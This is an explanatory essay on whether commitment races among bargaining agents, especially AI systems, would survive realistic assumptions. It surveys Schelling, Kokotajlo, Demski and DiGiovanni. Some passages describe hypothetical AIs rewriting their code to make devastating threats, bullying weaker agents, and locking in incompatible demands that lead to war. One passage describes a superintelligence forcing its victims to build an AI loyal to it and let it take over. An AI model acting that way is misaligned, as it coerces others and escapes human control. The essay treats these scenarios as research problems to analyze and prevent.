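# Are commitment races an artifact of idealized game theory?

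## What a commitment race is and what the argument assumes

In a commitment race, each of several agents gains by committing before the others do, so they all commit earlier than would be best for them collectively. The agents may be people, firms, governments or AI systems. A commitment is any step that makes an agent's later conduct predictable by removing or penalizing its other options, such as signing a contract with a penalty clause, burning a bridge behind one's army, or rewriting one's own code. The danger is that two agents bind themselves to incompatible demands and cannot back down. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of binding oneself in the 1950s, but the debate about races grew out of a 2019 forum post about advanced AI. People have argued since then over whether such races could happen among real agents or only among the idealized agents of game theory, the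 mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### Chicken and the demand game

The usual illustration of a commitment race is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. Each wants the other to give way, and the worst outcome is that neither does. The table gives one set of payoffs, with driver A's listed first.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
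|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver's best response is the action that gives the driver the highest payoff, given what the other driver does. In Chicken, it is always the opposite of the other driver's action. Going straight against someone who swerves gives 1 rather than 0, and swerving against someone who goes straight gives −1 rather than −10. So two outcomes are stable, each with one driver going straight and the other swerving, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which one occurs. In a third stable outcome, each driver goes straight at random with a probability of one in ten. Neither can then do better by changing alone, each gets −0.1 on average, and they crash in one out of a hundred meetings.

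Now suppose that A throws the steering wheel out of the window where B can see it. A can now only go straight, so B gets −1 for swerving or −10 for crashing, and swerves. Having fewer options helps A because B's choice depends on what B expects A to do. The first-mover advantage is the difference between the 1 that A gets this way and what A would have got if neither driver had committed. B could have had this advantage by committing first. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, neither can react to the other, and both get −10.

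Chicken allows each side only two actions, but bargaining usually allows many. The standard simple model of bargaining is the demand game, in which two players each claim a share of a prize and get nothing if the claims add up to more than the whole. In a version that Slepnev posed in 2011 and *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* repeats, each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers sum to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. Every pair that sums to exactly 10 is stable, even 9 and 1, because a player who knows that the other has written 9 can do no better than write 1. A player who commits to 9 first and lets the other know therefore gets 9. If both commit to 9 without knowing the other has done so, the claims sum to 18 and both get nothing.

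### Schelling's point about binding oneself

Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, from reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding text of game theory, rather than the book itself.

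His main example is a house sale. A buyer for whom a house is worth $20,000 would like to pay only $16,000. Telling the seller that he will go no higher does little good, because it isn't true. To make it true, he signs an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than it is worth to him. The seller can see this, and can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

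In the essay, Schelling also describes a driver who speeds up until he cannot stop, so that the other driver, on realizing this, has to yield. He borrows the term "last clear chance" from accident law to explain that a commitment leaves the other party with the last chance to avoid the collision. His real-life examples are milder. Union officials who want a $2 wage and expect management to offer $1.60 may stir up their members until the officials could not sign for much less than $2 even if they wanted to.

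To isolate the logic, Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely and everybody knows it. Whoever commits first wins. A buyer who says "$16,000, cross my heart" gets that price unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart." Schelling then had the two bargain by letter, with each letter binding its writer on signature but reaching the other side only later. Buyer and seller can now commit to different prices before either receives the other's letter, in which case there is no sale. A party may even benefit from being unable to receive mail, since a commitment it hasn't heard about cannot influence it.

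This fable already contains both parts of the later argument, the rush to commit first and the deadlock when two parties rush at once. Schelling also remarked that knowing the other side may already have signed deters people from committing. He introduced the fable as a model from which he had removed the practical problems, and in a footnote to the article he observed that persons and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. He thought that in most of the actual world, it is an empirical question who can commit, how, and with what assurance that the other side will understand the commitment.

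### Kokotajlo's argument

Schelling had described a tactic for negotiators. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) made it the basis of a warning about machines. The post, published on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, concerns agents that Kokotajlo calls consequentialists. He uses the word narrowly, for agents that look only at expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. If someone has rigged the situation so that giving in has the best expected consequences, such an agent gives in, even if the rigging was malicious.

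The argument then runs in five steps.

1. Consequentialists threaten those who will yield. Where an agent expects its victim to give in and not to retaliate, a threat costs little and brings something in. Kokotajlo's word for such agents is "bullies".
2. Consequentialists yield to commitments they have learned of, which makes them "cowards" as well. Reputation is the exception. Even a consequentialist will hold on to its lunch money if handing it over today invites more bullying tomorrow. Kokotajlo grants that reputation decides most ordinary quarrels, but he expects it to fail where the stakes are high enough or where reputation counts for little.
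3. So the agent that commits earlier gains. It chooses its demand, and the other adjusts. Repeated dealings need not cure this. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, shows that players who punish departures from an arrangement can sustain almost any arrangement, a lopsided one included. Kokotajlo infers that an early committer can keep its advantage even over agents that it will meet again.
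4. So each agent commits before it has thought enough. It does have a reason to wait, because an agent that knows more can choose a better commitment. But every agent also wants its commitment in place before others settle theirs, and this pushes the moment forward. Kokotajlo compares the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to pass, which lets a pot of money grow, or to stop and take the larger part of it. Both do well if both keep passing, yet each would like to stop just before the other does.
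5. So agents may lock in incompatible commitments. Two agents that bind themselves in ignorance of each other are in the position of the two drivers who have thrown away their wheels.

Kokotajlo's own example has two AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with abilities at least as broad as a person's). Each thinks for a while about game theory and commitment races, then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. But they define bullying slightly differently. One might count as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other any demand for more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are well-known standards of fair division. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without an agreement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the agreement that gives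 each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained, with that fraction as high as the available resources allow.

In many simple cases the two standards pick the same division, but they can differ when the agents' positions differ. Suppose that two agents have ten units of a resource to divide, that each gains in proportion to what it gets, and that the second has no use for more than five. The Nash solution gives them five each, because 5 × 5 = 25 is the largest possible product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts from the most each could get, ten for the first and five for the second, and gives each two-thirds of that, or about 6.7 and 3.3. If the first agent insists on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share and the second on its Nash share, the claims add up to about 11.7 units, more than the ten available. Each agent has a respectable principle behind its own claim and sees the other's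 claim as bullying.

In the story, the two meet many years after they modified themselves, learn about each other, and end up in all-out war. Better arguments don't help at that point, because each settled its standard when it knew less, in a way meant to withstand pressure.

Kokotajlo did not present this as likely. He warned at the top of the post that its strong claims were vaguely stated and weakly held, and after answering several objections he expected, he ended unsure whether the problem was a big one. By September 2020 he had grown more confident of its importance and had added that he considered it one of the most important things to be thinking about.

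### Logical time and updateless agents

In a commitment race, "first" and "earlier" refer to who has taken whose commitment into account. Kokotajlo says outright that he does not mean clock time. Each agent learns about the others along its own subjective timeline and makes choices as it goes. At any given point, a consequentialist gives in to the commitments it has learned about so far.

This ordering is called logical time. Demski (2018), in *Logical Time*, introduced it as an informal aid to intuition and asked readers not to take it too seriously. His first example is a chess player who considers moving a bishop, plays out the rest of the game in her head, and finds that she loses, so she doesn't move it. Her real move depends on the imagined game, so she is logically later than that game. Similarly, an agent that predicts another agent puts itself logically later than the behavior it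 predicts. Two agents that try to predict each other are competing to be later. Being later is often an advantage. But in a game like Chicken, a driver who predicts that the other will go straight has to swerve, so, as Demski notes, there is a sense in which one wants to be earlier.

Slepnev's number-writing game, between a human and an agent that can simulate the human completely, illustrates the oddity. If the agent simply runs the simulation and gives its best response, a human who knows this can write 9. The agent will predict the 9, write 1, and get the smaller share despite its far greater computing power. Who writes first doesn't matter. Schelling's correspondent who stays unreachable by mail has the same kind of advantage over one who reads every letter.

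An agent that foresees this trap has a motive to stop being the kind that learns of a demand and then gives in to it. One way is to become what decision theorists call an updateless agent, which follows the policy that looked best from an earlier state of belief, whatever it learns later. When an ordinary agent learns that the other player has written 9, it asks which number is best now and writes 1. An updateless agent asks which rule for answering 9s would have looked best before it knew anything about this particular player. If it believed then that others would study its rule and demand only what the rule allowed them, the best rule may well have been to refuse. In that case it refuses even when the other player really has written 9 and refusing loses it the one remaining unit. With other starting beliefs, the best rule might be to give in or to make demands of its own, so how good its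 policy is depends on the beliefs it started from.

*The Commitment Races problem* likens going updateless to making many commitments at once. The incentive to commit early thus becomes an incentive to go updateless early, when the agent knows least. This does less harm in the simple models that theorists can define exactly, because the agent starts with a complete grasp of logic and mathematics, lacks only observations, and can plan for whatever it may observe. A real agent keeps discovering consequences of things it already knew, including facts about game theory and about what other agents' programs will do. If it goes updateless early, it has to fix a policy for a later self whose reasoning it cannot yet follow. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad that he could not make the resolution binding.

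He thinks that the pressure is strongest in acausal bargaining, where agents exchange no messages and each acts on its own model of the other. A commitment affects the other agent as soon as that agent's model includes it, even if no one announces it. A driver in a game of Chicken might bluff by throwing a spare steering wheel out of the window, but an agent cannot bluff if others can follow its reasoning. Program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting, are a similar but more clearly defined case.

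Under these conditions, thinking before committing is risky. No real agent can work out everything at once, so each has to decide how long to spend on game theory and on predicting the others before it commits. But the longer it studies the others, the more of their commitments it learns about, and a consequentialist gives in to the commitments it knows about. Kokotajlo therefore argues that agents are under constant pressure to commit quickly and think afterwards. He presents this part of the argument as his own reading of a problem that Scott Garrabrant, Wei Dai and Demski had already described.

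### What has to hold for the race to occur

The five steps depend on several assumptions about the agents and how they bind themselves.

- Agents know enough, at the moment they commit, to pick a commitment that will pay.
- Binding is instant and permanent: an agent can do it in one step and cannot undo it later at any price.
- The other side learns of the commitment before making its own choice, and gives way.
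- Commitments are rigid and final, in that their content does not depend on later facts or on what others have committed to, and the parties do not afterwards replace a bad outcome with one that they all prefer.
- AI agents have these powers, so that they can bind themselves, and let others verify it, as readily as a driver in Chicken can throw away a steering wheel.

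## The case that commitment races are a product of the model

The general sceptical case starts from the fact that real bargaining rarely meets all of these assumptions. The model behind the race has two players, one meeting, one prize, and a move that binds instantly. People, firms and states deal with each other repeatedly, in front of others, with allies to call on and courts or rivals to answer to. They can't rewrite their own motives, and they often can't tell whether someone else is really bound. A sceptic concludes that the rush to commit would disappear if the model included these features.

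### What would make the race an artifact

A result is an artifact of an assumption if relaxing the assumption slightly makes the result vanish. For example, a pushed block slides forever on a frictionless table, but any friction at all will stop it. Commitment races would be an artifact in this sense if agents stopped racing as soon as their commitments became 99% reliable instead of perfectly reliable. If the first-mover advantage merely shrank by a percent or so, the idealized model would remain a good guide, just as a calculation that ignores air remains a good guide to a stone's fall when a little air slows it only a little.

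Almost every such model assumes that players choose exactly their best option. The economist David Levine, in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, points out that models are never correct, so there is no reason to presume that the players in them do better than "relatively well". Only some of the results behind the commitment race still hold if players choose an option that is close to their best.

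Kokotajlo compared the race to the centipede game. In a version with up to 100 turns, whoever stops at turn *t* gets *t* + 1 and leaves the other player *t* − 1. If nobody stops, each gets 100. Stopping now always gives a player one unit more than letting the other player stop on the next turn. A first player who reasons back from the last turn therefore stops at once and gets 2, while the other gets nothing. But if both players always pass, neither could have gained more than one unit by stopping. Players who ignore a gain of one unit in a hundred can finish with 100 each, so the immediate stop is an artifact of exact optimization.

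The prediction for Chicken is much more robust. A driver who faces a committed opponent loses 9 by refusing to swerve, so a little carelessness about payoffs won't change the choice. In the ten-unit demand game, robustness depends on the size of the demand. Refusing a demand for 9 means giving up only 1, while refusing a demand for 6 means giving up 4. The prediction that players give way to a commitment is therefore robust wherever refusing would lose them a lot. The pull towards ever earlier commitment may be less robust, at least to the extent that it resembles the centipede game.

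People who call the race unrealistic may mean any of three things. Some mean that real agents do not race at all. This is the claim that the race is an artifact, and supporting it requires a realistic change to the model that removes the incentive to commit first. Others mean that real agents race slowly and do little damage, because binding oneself takes effort and most clashes end in compromise. Such a race is not an artifact, and how much it matters depends on the stakes. Still others think the race is real only in acausal bargaining, between agents that never communicate. They have to say whether such bargaining ever takes place, since if it doesn't, there is no race.

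### Reputation, allies and third parties

In the discussion under *The Commitment Races problem*, one reader objected that games are always part of a larger context, and that reputation and collusion tend to make an analysis that ignores it fail. The reader imagined a driver who throws away the steering wheel but has a friend ready to jump in with a replacement. Even someone who could read an AI's code might not learn whether the AI was bound by a commitment, because help could come from outside the code. The reader also expected advanced AI systems to reason by rules of thumb, as people do, and regarded game theory as just one more way of understanding the world.

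This is a good reason to distrust forecasts read straight off a payoff table, but it doesn't show which way they are wrong. Outsiders can weaken a commitment, as the friend with the spare wheel does, and they can also strengthen it. Schelling's house buyer needed a third party to take his bet, and his union officials needed angry members behind them.

Reputation gives people a reason to resist bullies, but a negotiator known for never backing down has also committed herself without any contract. A player's Stackelberg payoff is what she could get by publicly committing to the best strategy before the others choose. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) gives conditions under which a player who is around for a long time can secure this payoff through reputation, when others think she might always follow a fixed strategy. In one class of cases, higher actions are worth more to her when she has received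 higher signals about her situation. She then secures the payoff if and only if the strategy she would like to be known for also calls for higher actions at higher signals. So reputation can sometimes replace an irreversible commitment, such as throwing away the steering wheel in a game of Chicken, though it takes longer to build.

When a reader asked how the folk theorem supports a first-mover advantage in repeated dealings, Kokotajlo answered that he hadn't meant that the theorem proves anything, and offered an intuition instead. If both players start out assuming that player 1 will forever punish any departure from player 1's favourite arrangement, player 1 will get it. Player 1 could create that assumption by committing credibly and being earlier in logical time. This makes a lopsided result possible in a repeated game but gives no reason to think it likely. Repeated play weakens the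 argument here but does not remove the incentive to commit first.

### Raw power

Another reader agreed with most of the post but wasn't convinced that the problem was very important, arguing that raw power, including intelligence, will always matter more than the upper hand in a negotiation. If one agent can lower another's payoff by at most *X*, even a perfect blackmailer can only make the victim accept a loss smaller than *X*. For example, if the victim's best option is worth 100 and *X* is 5, the blackmailer can make it accept an option worth 96 but not one worth 94, because refusing would leave the victim with at least 95.

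Threats achieve little when *X* is small, and the reader argued that when *X* is large, the threatening agent is probably so strong that it hardly needs the victim's cooperation. Threats would then matter only between agents of similar strength, or where agents can destroy far more than they can create. The reader thought both cases unlikely.

The bound on what a blackmailer can extract is sound, but the argument depends mostly on the two judgments of likelihood. With nuclear weapons, for example, destroying is far easier than creating. A state that could never conquer or outproduce its rival can still ruin the rival's cities, and it cares a great deal about what the rival does. Whether AI systems will be of similar strength depends partly on how many powerful ones there are. *The Polarity Problem* distinguishes a unipolar scenario, in which a single artificial superintelligence shapes the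 future, from a multipolar one, in which several do so by cooperating or fighting. The raw-power argument is persuasive in the unipolar case, because the leading system has no equals to race against, but in the multipolar case power alone doesn't determine who gives way.

Kokotajlo conceded that bargaining might hardly matter on Earth if one AI gained a large enough lead, credibility were hard enough to obtain, and direct methods were much easier. But he added that agents able to make commitments might still make them, and would still feel pressure to do so while they knew less. The reader allowed one exception, which would confine the race to acausal bargaining. Blackmail might seriously matter between superintelligences in different universes, which can model each other but can't use force. The reader doubted that this really happens but admitted having no strong argument against it.

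Research on war complicates the contrast between power and commitment. *War as a Commitment Problem* links preventive wars, preemptive attacks and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power to a common mechanism, in which large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war. The commitment problem is that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Power matters a great deal in such cases because commitment is missing. This gives the sceptic some support, since these wars come from too little ability to commit, whereas a commitment race requires a lot of it.

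### How rarely people bind themselves

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that people fairly rarely make threats, submit to them or get into costly fights, and that AI systems may turn out no worse. He replied that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, and that others would find the commitment easier to believe. Some AI bullies might also be harder to retaliate against and less restrained by reputation. He added that brutal threats and costly fights do happen among people, especially under anarchy. When a friend of his was a toddler, she used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asked readers to imagine how badly that would have gone if she had been physically able to make any credible commitment she liked.

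His replies matter because commitments to harsh demands could be rare for several reasons. People may have no incentive to make them, they may have the incentive but lack the means, or others may stop them. Only a missing incentive would support the claim that the race is an artifact.

The other two causes also have some support. One reader observed that people can change their minds even after swearing an oath, though doing so often hurts their reputation somewhat. Kokotajlo agreed that people can't make arbitrary commitments, but suggested that the urge to avenge a murdered family is arguably a commitment they are born with. He asked whether evolution had selected against the ability to make arbitrary commitments, which would suggest that creatures who could bind themselves at will tended to do badly.

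His best example of others stepping in is kidnapping. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, he argued, so they have exactly the weakness that the model assumes. Yet kidnapping is rare outside failed states because governments suppress it, even though the incentive remains. Governments make a much milder demand themselves, that people pay taxes and obey the law or go to jail. By analogy, AI systems would need some authority or shared set of norms to suppress exploitation among them. One critic in the discussion doubted that exploitation would stay mild. Today's exploiters have to keep their victims alive and working, and have to watch for revolts. A superintelligence could escape these constraints by demanding that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over.

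Even so, Kokotajlo's own forecast is fairly mild. He thought that if AIs took over the world and were as competent as people in these matters, by far the most likely outcome was that they would talk, squabble, perhaps fight here and there, and eventually form a stable government. He worked on the problem anyway because he considered the remaining risk unacceptably high. His view is quite close to that of the sceptics who expect a slow race with little damage, and they disagree mostly about how much weight to give a small chance of disaster.

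### Whether only a foolish agent would race

Another objection is that an AI that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would surely fall for many other arguments of the form "do this now, before it's too late", and so would be too gullible to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hoped that this was right but wouldn't count on it. Ordinary sales tactics give his caution some support. Salespeople tell customers that an offer is good only if they say yes right away, and this works on people who are otherwise competent.

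The objection also assumes that committing early is a mistake, but committing early helps an agent if the others will give way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, said the foolish agents are those who give way to unfair demands. On this view, the race depends on how agents respond to commitments, regardless of their general intelligence.

The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) states the argument confidently in its title, where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Its author had thought that an agent could easily resist acausal influence by not simulating the other agent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and gave up that defence, but still thought the proposed solution might work in a narrower way. If both sides race and make commitments that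 overlap a little, it could keep the small overlap from growing into a disaster. The fallback therefore assumes that superintelligences do race, and is meant to limit the damage.

### From an unrealistic model to a false conclusion

Experiments give another reason to be careful with one-shot games. Equilibrium analysis looks for outcomes where each player's choice is a best response to the others', and it usually predicts people's choices poorly the first time they play a game. Models in which people reason only a few steps ahead fit their play reasonably well. Jian-Qiao Zhu, whom Slashdot quotes on a recent study of strategic decisions, says that predictions improve when a model accounts for each game's difficulty. That difficulty depends partly on how hard the payoff differences are to compute and how many steps of reasoning a rational solution takes.

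These findings weaken predictions of the exact demands people will commit to, but they do less to show that commitment races aren't dangerous. Players who fail to reach an equilibrium can do much worse than the theory predicts. In Chicken, none of the three equilibria involves more than one crash in a hundred meetings. If each driver instead went straight half the time, they would crash in one meeting out of four.

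A game-theoretic model can describe agents who aren't good at game theory. Yoeli and Hoffman, in a book that MIT Sloan excerpted, argue that people optimize badly when they do it consciously but better when they rely on learned tastes and beliefs. Someone might acquire a taste for standing firm because it has worked, without ever thinking about commitment.

Every model is unrealistic somewhere, so a sceptic who wants to show that the race won't happen has to identify an unrealistic assumption that the result depends on. In Schelling's example, the house buyer's bet isn't irrevocable, since he can always pay more than $16,000 and forfeit the $5,000. A penalty of $4,000 would be just as effective, because any price above $16,000 would still cost him more than the house is worth to him. With a penalty of $3,000, the seller could hold out for almost $17,000, so the buyer's advantage would shrink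 but not vanish. Permanence is an idealization, but the buyer's advantage doesn't depend on it in this case. Believers in the race also have to show that their result doesn't depend on an idealization, since a race between perfectly bound agents doesn't by itself show that loosely bound ones would race too.

Each of the more specific objections is to a particular assumption: agents who are uncertain about the future may lose too much flexibility by committing early, commitment may be gradual and reversible, the other side may refuse to look at a threat or yield to it, and commitments may include conditions that leave room for agreement.

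## The case that the race survives more realistic assumptions

Defenders of the argument grant that no real agent binds itself instantly or predicts others perfectly. But they argue that a race requires only that each agent gain by committing somewhat earlier than would be best for all of them together, which can be true of slow and ignorant agents too. Some even argue that such agents are in more danger than the perfect agents in textbooks.

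### Committing too early without committing instantly

One reader thought Kokotajlo had overlooked uncertainty, arguing that commitment reduces an agent's flexibility, so an agent that knows how poorly it predicts the future will want to keep its options open. Kokotajlo replied that he had already taken this loss of flexibility into account. In his view, each agent has to balance the risk of committing in ignorance against the risk of committing too late, and each gains by committing earlier than they would all choose if they could coordinate.

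He calls this a collective action problem, meaning that each party acts sensibly for itself and the result is worse for everyone. In overfishing, for example, a fisher who takes one more boatload keeps the whole catch but bears only part of the harm from depleting the stock, so everyone fishes too much. Similarly, an agent that commits a little earlier gets the whole benefit of influencing the others, but they bear part of the harm because they now face a demand made in ignorance and a higher risk of deadlock. This can leave everyone worse off even if no agent is infinitely fast.

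On this account, the race doesn't disappear just because commitment is slow. If binding themselves takes a month of work, agents have a reason to start sooner. To rule out a race, a sceptic has to show that agents gain nothing by committing earlier, or that what they would learn by waiting is worth more than that gain.

The reply also establishes less than the original argument did. It shows in which direction agents will err but not by how much, and the error may be too small to notice, like a fishing fleet taking 2% too much. Kokotajlo's stronger claim, that agents gain by committing very early, depends on how the value of being first compares with the value of knowing more, and settling that requires numerical estimates.

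### Why AI systems might fare worse than people

People rarely make brutal threats or get into destructive fights, which is probably the best everyday evidence against the race. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* gives five reasons to doubt that this evidence carries over to AI, some stronger than others.

Kokotajlo begins with the ability to make devastating commitments. His example is grim trigger, the strategy of punishing someone forever after a single offence. A person who wanted to adopt it would have to stay vengeful for life. The fictional swordsman Inigo Montoya manages this, but Kokotajlo points out that even he couldn't do it on a whim. It took the murder of his father, whereas an AI might only have to change its code.

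His second reason is that an AI's commitments would be easier to believe, especially in acausal bargaining. The argument depends mostly on these two reasons. Both are predictions about what AI systems will be able to do, so they are only as strong as the evidence about real systems.

The third is that some AI bullies may be harder to retaliate against. A human bully has a body, a home and usually a family that an angry victim can reach. An AI's advantage here would depend on its circumstances, since a system that runs in one known building is an easy target.

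The fourth reason is reputation, which the payoffs for Chicken can illustrate. A driver who holds out against a committed driver loses 9 more than one who swerves. Suppose a driver known to swerve loses 1 in every later meeting, and a driver who has held out once is never bullied again. Holding out is then worth it if more than nine meetings lie ahead. If the loss from a crash were 1,000 instead of 10, it would be worth it only if more than 999 meetings lay ahead. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to be worse off on both counts, because the threats against them can be more devastating and they may not believe they live among many powerful agents who would bully them if they showed weakness. But an AI that expects to meet few powerful agents also has few to race against. This reason for expecting AI systems to be worse off is therefore strongest where a handful of powerful systems meet rarely,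 with a great deal at stake.

Part of Kokotajlo's fifth reason is that people sometimes get into terrible fights, and he wants AI systems to be less prone to them than people are. This is a reason to worry about the race even if the human record is a perfect guide to how AI systems will behave.

### Locking things in before understanding them

Defenders agree with the sceptics' common point that real agents are too clumsy to behave like the players in a game-theory textbook, but they find this alarming. A perfect reasoner that commits early at least knows what it is committing to, while an early AI system, or the company that builds it, may settle how the system bargains before anyone understands bargaining.

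Agents can end up with incompatible commitments without any race. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, from the research organization Center on Long-Term Risk, raises the concern that developers who work separately could give their systems different rules for bargaining, on purpose or by accident. It uses a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Their total payoff is highest if both choose Stravinsky, but the payoffs are more equal if both choose Bach. A system trained to favour the larger total and one trained to favour equality would end up at different concerts. Neither system is trying to commit before the other, so the example supports the fear of incompatible commitments better than the claim that agents compete to commit first.

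Kokotajlo describes several ways an early AI might become a consequentialist in his narrow sense, an agent that threatens the weak and yields to threats. Experts asked for a theory of rationality tend to choose an existing one that tells an agent to give its best response to its opponents, and developers might build that in. A young system might also pick up such ideas from its surroundings, as people do. Or it might learn to reason this way because doing so works well when an agent acts alone, and in many dealings with others. By the time the system could make itself more sophisticated, it might already be in a commitment race.

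Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies bargaining between AI systems, disagrees that a system clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to avoid commitment races. He argues that competence at problems an agent faces alone, or at collective action problems, does not imply competence at commitment races. One plausible reason is that learning more normally helps an agent that acts alone, so an agent trained on such problems would learn to gather information before acting. In a commitment race, it may then learn of a demand and give in to it. Ordinary collective action problems are also easier in one respect, because the parties often agree about which outcome to aim for, while bargainers may all want an agreement but prefer different ones.

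DiGiovanni thinks it is complacent to assume that early AI systems will definitely understand these problems better than people who have specialized in them. He also fears that human developers will make bad decisions first and pass them on, for instance by training a system to insist on a fair split without adding any other safeguard. The Center on Long-Term Risk shares this concern. In its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, it warns that AIs or the people overseeing them might lock in commitments that interfere with such improvements, which are changes to bargaining that leave every party at least as well off whatever their original strategies were.

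One reader of Kokotajlo's post offered anecdotal support. He knew of several groups that had ended up punishing each other indefinitely because they were coordinating on slightly different principles. Some of the people involved had studied these questions. He had also recently lost a deal because he understood the principles behind a proposed scheme just too late. He had assumed that AI systems would think fast enough to avoid this, until he imagined one telling another that the deal was off if it took more than ten computing cycles to answer. However fast the other system was, it could then use only answers it had worked out in advance. These stories lack detail and don't show how common such failures are, but they show people falling into something like the trap without perfect rationality or permanent commitments.

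### DiGiovanni's model of bargaining

These arguments are informal. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) is more systematic, though it is qualitative and has no equations. It starts from program games, in which programs can read each other, and then drops several of the usual assumptions. Its two AI agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource, which could be computing power, a legal settlement, or influence over the values of an AI they will train jointly.

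The interaction has two phases, separated by a time *T*. Before *T*, each agent works towards choosing a program to bargain for it. At any moment in this phase, an agent can do one of the following.

- It can commit to constraints on the program it will use, up to and including the choice of a single program. The commitment may take a while to reach the other agent.
- It can open or close an information channel, such as a server that both sides trust, through which it learns what the other has committed to.
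- It can prepare, by thinking more or by developing new ways to make commitments and check them.

*T* is the first moment when both agents know which single program the other has committed to. It arrives once the agents have chosen their programs and verified each other's, so they determine how long the first phase lasts. DiGiovanni clarified in a July 2026 edit to *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that *T* need not be an outside deadline.

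After *T*, the programs bargain. Each reports its demands and what it will do if the talks fail, which may be anything from leaving the resource alone to starting a fight. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. If they are incompatible, as when Alice has locked in a demand for 50% and Bob one for 70%, each program does what it said it would do if the talks failed.

A program's demands can depend on what it learns about the other program. In DiGiovanni's simplified example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept. Otherwise it takes no less than half and fights over any disagreement. If Bob always yields, Alice gets the whole resource. If he insists on exactly half, they split it, and if he insists on 70%, they fight. So Alice doesn't have to choose between one rigid demand and surrender.

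The first phase is important because agents can bind themselves a little at a time. Alice might first commit never to accept less than 50% and leave everything else open. She might hand her remaining decisions to a successor, or resolve to become updateless, which DiGiovanni also counts as a commitment. Partial commitments let an agent settle some things early and keep thinking about the rest. But they can also make agreement impossible before either agent has chosen a program. If Alice has committed to refuse less than 50% and Bob has committed to refuse less than 60%, no division can satisfy both.

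Another difficulty is that players can close their information channels. Suppose Alice has a sophisticated program in mind but can't yet commit to it credibly. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a high demand, hoping she will adapt to it. She can discourage him by closing her channel until she is ready, like Schelling's bargainer who can't receive mail. But Bob can do the same, and then each may commit without knowing what the other has done.

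### Which idealizations the model drops

The table compares some common assumptions with what DiGiovanni allows.

| Common assumption | What the model allows |
|---|---|
| The agents commit at the same moment | They may commit at different times |
| Each binds itself completely in one step | Each may make a series of partial commitments as it learns about the other |
| Their abilities stay the same | They may develop new ways to make or verify commitments |
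| They play an equilibrium | They may have mistaken beliefs about each other before *T*, and their programs may clash |
| They maximize expected utility and follow a particular decision theory | They may do neither |
| They can rewrite themselves in fine detail and read each other's code | They may be unable to |

DiGiovanni's model keeps some other idealizations. All commitments are fully credible, and neither agent has private information, such as knowledge of its own strength that it can't prove to the other. Only two agents interact at a time, so reputation plays no explicit part. The model also leaves out the human developers' strategic choices.

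Sceptics doubt that commitments are ever fully credible, and they regard reputation and third parties as the main reasons why people rarely end up in such conflicts. DiGiovanni agrees that real agents will have private information and make commitments that are less than fully credible. He keeps the simpler assumptions because he doesn't expect these complications to change the qualitative conclusions about the most promising ways to prevent conflict, such as safe Pareto improvements. That is a good reason if the aim is to choose among remedies, but it does less to answer someone who doubts that there is a problem.

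Assuming away private information makes DiGiovanni's case harder to make, because it removes a standard explanation of why states fight wars that both sides would rather avoid. If Alice and Bob can still fail to agree, the failure has some other cause. The effect of assuming full credibility is less clear, because credibility makes threats more effective but also lets agents make reliable promises and build exceptions into their demands.

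Another simplification is to treat every clash as all-out war. Overlapping demands can instead lead to limited punishment, but the losses still grow with the overlap. A reader suggested a milder rule for two agents who each commit to taking 51%. Each agent destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, then destroys another half point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If they start at 50% each, the rounds of punishment settle at 47% each, so the agents lose six points in total over demands that overlap by two. Under the same kind of rule, two agents who each demanded 60% would end up with only 20% each.

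### Why Alice and Bob may still fail to agree

If Alice and Bob can make conditional commitments and have no secrets, it seems they should always be able to find compatible demands. DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"*, a later post in the same series, examines three ways they might try to guarantee this.

Bob's simplest option is to look at Alice's program on the server before he chooses his own. But Alice may have foreseen this. If Bob looks, he probably means to adapt to what he sees, which makes him more likely to concede. Alice therefore has an incentive to make her program demand more if Bob looked first. If she can't do that, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand once he has looked.

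Suppose looking would leave Bob with 30% of the resource for certain. If he doesn't look, he gets 50% if the two demands are compatible and nothing otherwise. If he cares only about his average share, he does better not to look whenever he thinks the chance of compatible demands is above 60%. If the chance is 80%, not looking is sensible but still leaves him with a one-in-five chance of conflict.

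Bob could instead choose his program blindly but have it lower its demands whenever they clash with Alice's. This has the same problem, because Alice has an incentive to make her program demand more from any program that backs down this way.

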